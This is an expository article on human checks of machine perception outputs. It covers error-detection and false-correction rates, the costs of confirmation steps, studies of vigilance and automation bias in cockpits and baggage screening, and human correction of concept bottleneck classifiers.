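# Human checks on automated perception: how often people catch errors and what confirmation steps cost

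## What a confirmation step is and how its worth is measured

Many computer systems work in two stages. First, software turns a photograph, a speech recording, a scanned page or other raw input into a reading that a program can use, such as a word, a number, a label or a possible match between two faces. Then it acts on that reading. The first stage makes mistakes, so designers often have the system show a person the reading and ask whether it is right before acting on it.

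People who check a machine's readings miss some of its mistakes and change some readings that were right, and each question takes up their time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for the human oversight of AI systems, that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. Whether a particular check is worth having depends on a few rates, most of which researchers can measure.

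### From sensor to decision

Suppose an employee photographs a restaurant receipt with a phone app for expenses. The app finds the line with the total, transcribes the characters "18.40", converts them into an amount of money, labels that amount as the total (not the subtotal or the tip), and files a claim. Everything the app produces before it files the claim is an *intermediate output*, which is what a perception system reports before a person or machine uses it to make a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automated work into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Intermediate outputs come from the first two.

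An error can enter at any stage. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) distinguishes the characters on the page, the value that software derives from them, and the business meaning of that value. A European receipt for 1,250 euros may read "1.250,00 EUR". Software can transcribe this correctly but take the dot for a decimal point and file a claim for 1.25 euros, an error that someone who checks only the transcription will miss.

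A *confirmation step* is a point at which a person must accept, reject or correct an intermediate output before the system continues. In the app, it might be a screen with a crop of the receipt, the figure 18.40 underneath, and two buttons. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an early example, a 1999 calendar assistant called LookOut. It searched an email for the date and time of a meeting, filled in an appointment, and displayed its guesses for the user to edit and save.

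Approving a final answer is a different job from confirming a reading. Suppose the app misreads a total of 18.40 as 78.40 and the claim reaches a manager as "Meals, $78.40". The manager judges whether the claim is reasonable, and $78.40 is a reasonable amount for dinner, so the wrong digit is much harder to spot than it was beside the photograph. Conversely, an employee who confirms the figure 18.40 has not checked whether the app charged it to the right project.

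In *monitoring*, by contrast, the system runs by itself, and a person watches and steps in only when it fails. The app would file every claim while a bookkeeper loosely watched them go through. The system doesn't wait for a response, so a lapse of attention lets an error through, leaving no record. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching. A confirmation step at least requires an action, even if it is only a tap on "OK".

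### Counting what the check does

Lonkar proposes that evaluations of human review record four outcomes separately: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. Two rates describe the reviewer's performance, excluding the cases passed on. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches. The *false correction rate*, f, is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. In *Bias in the Loop*, a study of how people review AI suggestions, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) call missed errors undercorrection (rate 1 − d) and false corrections overcorrection (rate f).

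A detection rate means little without the false correction rate. An appendix to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who faces no limit on false alarms could detect every error by rejecting everything. For example, an employee who rejected every receipt would score d = 100% but be useless as a checker.

Now let p be the machine's error rate, and assume for the moment that the person correctly fixes every error they catch. An output can then be wrong at the end in only two ways. Either the machine got it wrong and the person missed it, which happens with probability p(1 − d), or the machine got it right and the person spoiled it, which happens with probability (1 − p)f. The *residual error*, the error rate left after the check, is the sum:

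residual error = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Suppose employees catch 60% of the app's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct readings. These values are invented for illustration. The table shows the results of checking 1,000 receipts when the app misreads 5% of them and when it misreads 0.5%.

| Per 1,000 receipts | App wrong 5% of the time | App wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 50 | 5 |
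| Wrong, and the person catches it | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong, and the person misses it | 20 | 2 |
| Right, and the person spoils it | 19 | about 20 |
| Wrong after the check | 39 | about 22 |

The check lowers the worse app's error rate from 5% to 3.9% but raises the better app's from 0.5% to about 2.2%, even though the same people check both with the same care. This happens because the better app gets only 5 of every 1,000 readings wrong, so people have few errors to catch and 995 correct readings that they can make wrong by mistake.

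The point at which the check neither helps nor harms is where the errors it removes equal the errors it adds, so that pd = (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

break-even p = f / (d + f)

which is 0.02/0.62 here, or about 3.2%. Below that error rate the app is better off alone. The expression also shows where improvement is worth most. Raising d from 60% to a perfect 100% moves the break-even point only from 3.2% to 2.0%. Cutting f from 2% to 0.2% moves it to 0.3%. When a machine is already accurate, a reviewer who leaves correct readings alone matters more than one with a sharp eye, and yet the detection rate is the figure that sounds impressive.

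Some systems send a rejected reading for a second scan or to a colleague instead of overwriting it. A false rejection then causes a delay without adding an error, and the delay counts as part of the time the check takes.

### What a check costs

The *friction* of a check, c, is the time, extra steps, effort and interruption it adds per output checked. The person catches an error in a fraction pd of the outputs checked, so the friction per error caught is c/(pd). If a glance at the receipt takes five seconds, catching one error takes a little under three minutes of checking when the app is wrong 5% of the time, and about 28 minutes when it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

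That figure makes the check look better than it is, because it ignores the correct readings that people change to wrong ones. In the 5% case, the check removes 30 errors and adds 19, a net reduction of 11 per 1,000 receipts. It therefore takes about seven and a half minutes per net error removed.

Whether this is a good price depends on what an error does later. Lonkar derives the rule from expected losses. If an error costs L, letting a reading through unchecked costs pL on average. Checking it costs c at once, plus L times the residual error. The check is worth making only if the loss it avoids exceeds its cost:

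(p − residual error) × L > c

Suppose it takes accounts staff ten minutes to undo a wrong claim. At p = 5%, the check saves 1.1% of 600 seconds, or 6.6 seconds per receipt, and takes five, for a net saving of 1.6 seconds. If undoing the claim takes five minutes, the check saves only 3.3 seconds, which is less time than it takes, even though it still makes the records more accurate. At ten minutes per wrong claim, the lowest error rate that justifies asking rises from 3.2% to about 4.6%.

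A system does not have to ask about every output. Horvitz compared three options for the LookOut scheduling assistant: do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead. The expected value of each depends on the probability that the user wants an appointment. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one, because a question with an obvious answer is a nuisance. The assistant therefore does nothing when the probability is below a lower threshold, acts when it is above an upper one, and asks in between. The thresholds change with circumstances, since an interruption is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work.

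The same logic underlies *selective checking*, in which people see only the outputs most likely to be wrong or to change the result. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) develops such a policy for environmental AI. It proves that a team with time for a fixed number of cases should take those with the largest expected saving, and that each further case saves less than the one before. Selective checking works only if the system's confidence tracks its actual errors, because a misreading that the app reports with high confidence never reaches a person.

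### Where the formula is too simple

Catching an error doesn't guarantee that it will be repaired. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the main US food-aid programme, assigns separate probabilities to the two steps. In its central case, an AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and human reviewers successfully correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Failed corrections still use up review time. For the receipts, an 80% repair rate would lower the effective detection rate from 60% to 48%. The residual error at p = 5% would rise from 3.9% to 4.5%, and the break-even point from 3.2% to 4%.

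Some errors also do more harm than others, but the formula counts them equally. Lonkar contrasts a wrong letter in a narrative passage with an amount that changes from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00. A reviewer who fixes twenty misspelt restaurant names but overlooks one misplaced decimal point has a high detection rate, yet has missed the error that does the most harm. One remedy is to calculate the rates separately for each kind of field. Another is to weight misses and false alarms differently, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* does, while also counting reviewers' own mistakes.

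A firm that wants to drop the check because its app is accurate needs evidence about p, and a run of correct results is weaker evidence than it looks. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent fields without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a thousand. Receipts from one restaurant chain share a template, so they are not independent, and a firm testing on them would need more fields than that.

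The most serious simplification is to treat d as a constant, because d tends to fall as p falls. Two well-known reasons are complacency, where people check less because the system has usually been right, and the prevalence effect, where people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. But d would fall even for a checker without these weaknesses. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then more slowly. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed error wastes ten hours. To minimise total time, a worker should not check at all if the tool errs less than about 0.85% of the time, and above that rate should check for longer the worse the tool is. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the worker should check for nearly nine minutes and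 would catch 83% of errors. With one that is wrong 1% of the time, the worker should check for only 50 seconds and would catch 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of outputs end up with a missed error. In this model, a better tool saves time but does not reduce the share of outputs with a missed error until it is good enough to use unchecked.

The 0.85% in Lijo's model reflects only the time spent checking, because the model's worker never spoils a correct draft. The 3.2% for the receipts reflects only false corrections, and a real check involves both. Also in Lijo's model, if the tool is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time and the worker believes the error rate is a tenth of what it is, the worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner. But once the errors that slip through are counted, the task takes the equivalent of 33.5 minutes longer overall. An organisation that measured only its staff's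 time would see only the 12-minute saving.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The two rates d and f are also linked. An employee who decides to be more suspicious will catch more errors and spoil more correct readings. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements from uncertain evidence, distinguishes two quantities that determine the rates. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong readings from right ones, given what they can see. The *threshold* is how much evidence of an error they require before they reject a reading. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this approach to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

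The usual version of the theory assumes that evidence follows one bell curve for correct readings and another for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. A person with d = 60% and f = 2% has a sensitivity of about 2.3. If the same person becomes more suspicious, so that only the threshold changes, they catch 80% of errors but spoil 7.1% of correct readings. At p = 5%, this leaves a residual error of 7.8%, which is higher than with no check. If they become more reluctant instead, they catch only 40% of errors but spoil only 0.5% of correct readings, which leaves a residual error of 3.5%, the lowest of the three.

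*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI-assisted work as signal detection and gives the standard rule for when to reject a reading. The best threshold equals the odds that the reading is right, multiplied by the stakes of a false alarm relative to those of a miss. If the stakes are equal and 5% of readings are wrong, a person should reject a reading only when the evidence is at least 19 times likelier to come from a wrong reading than from a right one. If 0.5% are wrong, the evidence must be at least 199 times likelier. The threshold should be lower when missing an error does far more damage than rejecting a correct reading, so a check that makes no sense for lunch receipts may make sense for a payment instruction.

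An interface can change either a person's sensitivity to errors or their threshold for objecting, without changing the other. Showing an enlarged crop of the receipt next to the figure raises sensitivity because it makes a wrong digit easier to see. A pre-selected "Accept" button, or a form that demands a written reason for every rejection, changes how much doubt a person needs before they object, without making the digit easier to read.

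*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports such a shift in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked unaided, some saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further aids, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but saw no recommendation. The recommendations lowered the threshold of evidence for saying the theme was present by 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations relative to the unaided group. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

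The size of the shift may not carry over to checking receipts, because that experiment used word puzzles and its threshold was for saying yes to a theme, not for overruling a machine. Still, the experiment shows that a team tracking only accuracy could miss a change in the kind of mistakes its reviewers make. People who saw a plain recommendation also decided faster, in 28.9 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 for those who explored the evidence without one.

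### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It produces two kinds of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on automated aids, Skitka defines an *omission error* as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, and a *commission error* as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

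Both errors can happen with the expense app. If the app highlights doubtful fields in yellow and the employee checks only those, missing a wrong date that isn't highlighted, that is an omission error. If the employee taps "Accept" when the screen shows 78.40 but the paper in their hand shows 18.40, that is a commission error. Both lower d, so the residual-error formula doesn't distinguish them, but they need different remedies. Skitka's research group also asked whether people who commit commission errors fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. Putting the photograph next to the figure could help people who don't look, but it would do little for those who already have the evidence and trust the machine more.

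Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they consider its definition simplified compared with decades of psychological research. They also doubt that the provision will be easy to enforce, because for many decisions the correct answer is hard or impossible to establish. Even where the answer is known, one accepted error is weak evidence of automation bias, because the employee may have been tired or the print may have been faint. To attribute misses to automation bias, an experimenter needs to know how often people make the same mistake on the same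 material without the machine.

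## Watching for rare failures in simulators, cockpits and baggage screening

People miss rare events even without automated help. During the Second World War, psychologists began measuring how often, after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators missed targets on long watches. Later researchers studied what happens when monitoring is mostly automated and a person has to notice when the automation fails.

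### The clock test

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the Air Force's problem with a task that reproduced the dullest part of radar watching. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped two steps. Participants sat alone with the clock for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. There were twelve double jumps in each half-hour, so about one step in 150 was a signal.

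People caught roughly 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly 75% in the second, and the decline was slow after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. The jumps were as visible at the end as at the beginning, and a telephone call partway through the watch brought performance back up, so eye fatigue is a poor explanation for the decline. Across 37 later studies that used simple signals, the share people caught depended mainly on how well they did at the start, how long the watch lasted, and whether the signal involved movement.

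Some of the decline in detections comes from a change in threshold. People who have seen few signals become less willing to report one, and their false alarms tend to fall along with their detections.

In Mackworth's study, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points, mostly early on, and participants still caught around three in four signals. Later writers often overstate this result by citing it as proof that people cannot watch at all.

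### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, built the vigilance findings into a general argument about automation. She called it *Ironies of Automation*, meaning by irony a result that is the direct opposite of what one would expect. The argument goes like this:

1. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable. They leave the operator the tasks that they cannot work out how to automate.
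2. Most of what remains is watching the system and taking over when it fails.
3. People cannot keep up effective watching for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm could do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed.
4. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Operators who once ran the plant by hand get rusty, and their successors never had the practice at all.
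5. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong. Working out the state of the process takes time, and an unusual fault needs a better operator than routine running does.
6. The more reliable the automation, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training.

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes complacency as a further link between steps 2 and 3. Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement in that even a fresh operator may check less, because the system has worked for months. Mackworth's participants had no such reason to trust the clock.

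Mackworth's data support a weaker version of step 3 than Bainbridge's. Steps 4 and 5 may still be right, but they concern effects on operators over months and years, which a laboratory session of an hour or two can't test. *AI and the ironies of automation* raises the same worry about people who check language models' output, because checking depends on skills they now practise less.

Bainbridge also considered an old remedy, similar to a confirmation step, in which plant managers made operators write down instrument readings at regular intervals to force them to look. She objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also tap "Accept" under a figure on a receipt without noticing the figure.

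### Steady reliability and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the first direct test of complacency. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in a set of tanks, while an automatic routine detected and corrected engine gauges that drifted out of range. Participants were supposed to catch any drifting gauge the routine missed.

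The experimenters set the routine to catch a constant 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants caught about 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its rate was constant, and about 82% when it switched. The gap appeared after around 20 minutes.

Averaged over time, the two sets of participants faced about the same number of failures, so a formula that takes only the machine's average error rate would predict the same detection rate for both. But people keep checking a system when its quality visibly varies, because the variation gives them a reason to keep looking. They stop watching closely when the quality is steady, even if it is mediocre.

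Parasuraman and colleagues then removed the joystick and fuel-tank tasks, leaving people with only the gauges to monitor. People caught nearly all the failures, whatever the pattern of reliability. This is the most encouraging early result for designers of confirmation steps, because such a step can pause all other tasks and show one person a single reading.

However, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), found that people also follow faulty aids when they have nothing else to do, for instance when they interpret heart traces with a computer's help. This may be because heart traces are harder to interpret than gauges. Anyone who looks at a gauge in the red zone can see the problem, so the task is almost entirely paying attention, but a person can look straight at a heart trace and still prefer the computer's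 interpretation.

### The same events with and without an aid

The evidence so far doesn't show how the same people, or similar ones, would have done without an aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in a 1999 paper, and Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

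The aid was wrong 12 times over the eight flights. It failed to report six events that needed a response and gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was fallible and the instruments were always right, so students could find the correct response by checking the instruments.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
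|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a false directive | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The unaided figure for false directives follows by subtraction from the total; these students received no directives to obey.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% of the same events for students without it. When the aid gave a false directive, students followed it 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter followed all six false directives. The discussion in Skitka's report gives 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, but the report's average of 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%. This agrees with the 41% miss rate quoted from the published paper in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*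 (2000).

Retellings of this experiment usually leave out the bottom row, which shows that the aid made people better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid got right and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, an aid would have to be wrong on about 20% of events, split evenly between silences and false directives, before they would do better without it. However, all of the harm was on the events that a human check is meant to catch. People with the aid missed two in five of those events, while people without it were almost perfect.

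Skitka tried several remedies in a follow-up with 144 students. Some students worked in pairs, sharing responsibility for monitoring with a co-pilot. She taught some that they *must* verify every directive, whereas the usual instructions said only that they could. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each directive. None of these changes reduced either kind of error. Over the whole experiment, people missed 31% of unannounced events and followed 54% of false directives.

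One remedy that did help was teaching some participants about two mistakes people tend to make with automated aids, and how to avoid each. These participants followed 43% of false directives, against 64% for people with the usual training, but they missed as many unannounced events as anyone else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is a little too strong if it means that training never reduces it.

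The failure of the "Verify" prompt is directly relevant to confirmation steps. The prompt was very easy to add, but it didn't help. It appeared with every directive, right or wrong, and the simulation continued whether or not anyone verified the directive. The training didn't help people catch events the automation missed, probably because silence doesn't give a trained person a reason to be suspicious, whereas a false directive does.

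### The engine-fire checklist

The best-known result in this literature comes from a flight simulator study of professional pilots, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992). As usually reported, a faulty automated checklist led 75% of pilots to shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% in the comparison condition.

The retellings don't make the comparison condition clear enough. Jovchevski and colleagues call it a traditional checklist, and Aviation Today specifies paper. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) seems to have described the same simulation a year earlier. Twelve airline crews flew a routine short-haul trip of four legs, and the study compared a paper checklist, an electronic one that required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand, and one that sensed which items were complete and ticked them off automatically. The 75% figure is for the automatic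 checklist, and the 25% figure is for paper.

If that identification is right and the crews were divided equally, each condition had four crews, and the famous percentages are three crews out of four against one out of four. With groups that small, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would appear by chance about half the time even if the checklists made no difference. The result is a striking anecdote from a careful simulation, but it is too weak to justify how it has been cited for 30 years, and "75% of pilots" misleads readers about how many people were involved.

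Unfortunately, retellings also omit the middle condition. A checklist that makes the crew acknowledge each item is a confirmation step, while one that ticks items off by itself leaves the crew to monitor. Degani and Palmer designed their comparison around that difference, although four crews per version would have been too few to settle whether it matters.

Another simulation, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, provides better evidence that pilots follow false alarms. During the flight, the crew-alerting system gave a false engine-fire warning. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a real fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer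 to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the right rule but didn't apply it, so asking reviewers whether they would verify a machine's reading reveals little about whether they do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but an employer can't easily create that feeling by instruction. The pilots also tended to remember cues that had never been there, which is a problem for any system that relies on reviewers' own reports of what they checked.

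Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias *weak* when a person never consults the contrary evidence and *strong* when the person knows of it but follows the machine anyway. If a pilot wrongly shuts down an engine on a machine's advice, the shutdown alone doesn't show which kind of bias was involved. A log of what the pilot looked at would help to distinguish them, but few organisations keep a comparable log for their reviewers.

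### How far the laboratory results carry over

There is little evidence that professionals do better than the participants in the controlled experiments, most of whom were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake and a few minutes' training. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure complacency. In the cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation failed to announce, perhaps because they had learned that a machine that nearly always works rarely needs checking.

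A more serious difficulty is that the automation in these experiments failed far more often than any airline would accept. Skitka's aid failed to announce an event about once every 11 minutes, and the gauge routine in the 1993 experiment failed at least twice in every ten minutes, even at its better setting. If anything, the laboratory detection rates are probably optimistic for a system that fails once a month, because frequent failures give people practice at catching them and a reason to look. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman used a single failure in a half-hour session, and participants were less likely to catch it late in the session than early on.

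Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a person with several things to watch should look least often at the ones that seldom go wrong. Even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures, so a miss doesn't prove complacency. To call people complacent, an experimenter has to show that they looked less often than they should have. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects to "over-reliance" because the term presupposes a cause and leads organisations to retrain staff when the cause may lie elsewhere.

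This seems right as a point about blame. Lijo's model of checking gives a similar result, in which even a worker with no psychological weaknesses stops checking when the tool is good enough. The 1993 experiment is also consistent with this, since people looked more when reliability was changing and they could learn something by looking.

Skitka's data fit this explanation less well. If the students had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it didn't. They also reported putting in as much effort as the students without an aid. On average they guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still failed to look, even though they believed nearly one event in five would go unannounced. A student who responded to correct prompts as the aided group did, and handled the 12 aid failures as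 the unaided group did, would have got about 95 events out of 100 right instead of 89. The experiment didn't measure what the students would have given up by looking more, so it isn't proof that they were irrational. But their low estimates of the aid's reliability make simple overtrust an unlikely explanation.

The dispute matters less to a designer than to a manager deciding whom to discipline, because people who look away from a reliable machine miss its errors whether they do so out of laziness or good sense.

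### Rare targets in X-ray images

An airport baggage screener is in some ways better placed than the pilots. Each bag stops on the screen, and the screener must decide before it moves on. This is in effect a confirmation step, and it removes most of the problem of looking away, but not the problem that almost every bag is harmless.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner isolated the prevalence effect in a 2005 paper in *Nature*. Volunteers looked at cluttered pictures of everyday objects and said whether each contained a tool. The researchers changed only how often tools appeared. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

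Part of the reason was that people gave up quickly in the condition with few tools, answering "no" in less time than they typically needed to find one. In later experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe's group traced the effect mainly to the threshold, not to sensitivity.

At an airport, a miss may let a weapon onto an aircraft, while a false alarm means that somebody opens a bag. A higher threshold for rare targets would be sensible if these errors were equally serious. Because a miss is far worse, a threshold based only on how often targets appear is too high when they are rare.

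In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested that people who press "no" hundreds of times sometimes do so by reflex and realise a moment later that they saw a target. When they let participants take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that with harder images, including simulated luggage, this option removed only some of the extra misses. An undo button is still one of the cheapest improvements to any system in which people answer the same question all day.

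Trained staff also show the effect. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues had 125 newly trained US airport screeners search five blocks of simulated bags during their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags held a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags held one, and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. The fifth block was like the first three. The screeners caught more threats when threats were common. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, so some of the benefit carried over. Since every screener saw the blocks in the same order, practice may account for some of that improvement.

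### Planted threats

Airports use *threat image projection* daily. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the threat, a message identifies it as artificial and the screener clears the bag. A message also appears if the screener misses it. Screeners therefore see threats more often than passengers bring them and get feedback they almost never get from real bags. The process also produces a record of their hits and misses.

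The record of which planted threats were caught may be the most valuable part. In ordinary work nobody knows how many threats went through, so a detection rate can be calculated only for planted ones. The estimate for any one person is rough. If a screener catches 40 of 50 planted threats, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 67% and 89%. Staff rankings based on numbers like that mostly reflect luck. The same data are much more informative when pooled over a whole checkpoint.

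It is harder to establish whether planting threats raises detection of real ones, because real ones are so rare. The experiments with bursts of common targets and full feedback support the principle. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that brief retraining of this kind helped people keep a better threshold during long runs with rare targets, after several other remedies had failed. Screeners see threats less often with occasional planted images than in a block where half of the bags hold one, so planting images probably works less well.

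The lower threshold that improves detection also produces more false alarms. Suppose a screener has a sensitivity of 2.5 (an invented figure) and planted items shift only the threshold, raising detection from 70% to 93%. Those were the detection rates for the rarest and most common tools in the *Nature* experiment. False alarms would then rise from 2.4% to about 15%. Among 1,000 bags, ten of which hold a threat, the screener would find two more threats and send about 128 more harmless bags to be searched by hand. At two minutes a bag, the extra searches would take over four hours.

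An airport might well accept that trade-off. An accounts department that planted false receipts among its employees' expense claims probably should not, because staff who reject readings more readily also overwrite more correct figures, unless rejected readings get a second look. The department could still plant a few wrong receipts, and some known to be right, to measure how often staff catch errors and how often they reject correct readings.

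Planted items can also differ from real ones. Pasted images may have telltale edges, in which case screeners learn to spot the pasting. The variety of planted items matters too. In 2014, Mitroff and Adam Biggs published an analysis of millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden objects in luggage. Some objects appeared in far fewer than one bag in a hundred, and players missed these much more often than objects that appeared regularly, even though they frequently found other forbidden objects. An image library full of knives may therefore do little to help screeners detect a kind of bomb they have seen only once, in training.

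## Correcting the visual features an image classifier reports

Some image classifiers first list the features they find in an image, such as a white throat or a striped chest, and then use the list to choose a label. A person can check the list one entry at a time, and if they change an entry, the classifier updates the label. This is closer to checking a stated fact than to airport screening, where a person searches a whole image and gives one verdict.

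Asking people to correct the visual features a classifier reports is appealing because someone who can't name a species of sparrow can still see whether its chest has stripes. Computer scientists have often tested this with simulated users but only occasionally with real ones, who have benefited much less.

### Features first, then a label

Researchers call this design a *concept bottleneck model*, where a "concept" is a feature with a name that people understand. An encoder, g, assigns a value to each named feature of an image x, and a predictor, f, uses those values to produce a label, so the whole model is f(g(x)). (This f is not the false correction rate, which is also written f.) The list of features is a bottleneck because the predictor never receives the image. When a user overwrites a feature's value, the predictor recalculates the label.

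Suppose a model has to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows, and the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow. The encoder gives each feature a value between −1 (certainly absent) and +1 (certainly present). The six features below come from a real experiment, but the values are invented.

| Feature | Species it points to | Encoder's value | In the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crested head | Savannah | +0.1 | Present |
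| White throat | Savannah | +0.4 | Present |
| Striped chest | Savannah | −0.9 | Present |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | Le Conte's | −0.2 | Absent |
| Warm-coloured chest | Le Conte's | −0.2 | Absent |
| Plain sides | Le Conte's | +0.3 | Absent |

Suppose the predictor adds the three Savannah values and subtracts the three Le Conte's values. The score is −0.3, which the standard logistic formula converts into a 43% probability of Savannah, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". The user sees dark streaks on the chest and clicks "striped chest". This replaces −0.9 with +1, which raises the score to 1.6 and the probability of Savannah to 83%, so the model switches its prediction to Savannah. The user doesn't need to know what a Savannah sparrow looks like, and the prediction changes even though a second mistake, "plain sides", is left uncorrected.

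### Corrections from an oracle

The idea is old, but more accurate neural networks had displaced it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested what happens when a person corrects the features. One of their models identified 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no features. Another graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint.

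Requiring a model to base its predictions only on a list of features can make it less accurate. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, while a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained separately misidentified 24%. Corrections therefore had to lower the bottleneck model's error rate by 6.5 percentage points just to match the ordinary network. There was no such loss of accuracy on the knee images.

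Replacing two of the ten knee features with their true values cut the model's typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but this required correcting several groups of related features.

A program, not a radiologist, made the corrections. The program, which Koh and colleagues call an oracle, looked up the recorded value of each feature and inserted it. It has a detection rate of 100% and a false correction rate of zero, and its answers take no time. The recorded knee values came mostly from one radiologist's earlier reading, and radiologists use those same features to assign the grade, so each correction also gave the model part of the answer. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the test assumes experts never misidentify a feature, and they leave the question of whether a radiologist and a model together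 would beat either alone to "more careful human studies".

Even perfect corrections can fail if the encoder and the predictor are trained together and rewarded mainly for the final label. The encoder's values can then drift towards whatever helps the predictor and no longer match the feature's name. In one knee model trained this way, inserting the true values slightly increased the error. Training the predictor separately, on true feature values, avoids the problem. The separately trained version did best once the oracle had replaced all ten features, but did slightly worse than the others when nobody corrected anything.

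The oracle had another advantage in the bird task. Because the dataset's feature labels are noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same features by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. The oracle's answers therefore describe the species and give information about the right label that may not be in the photograph.

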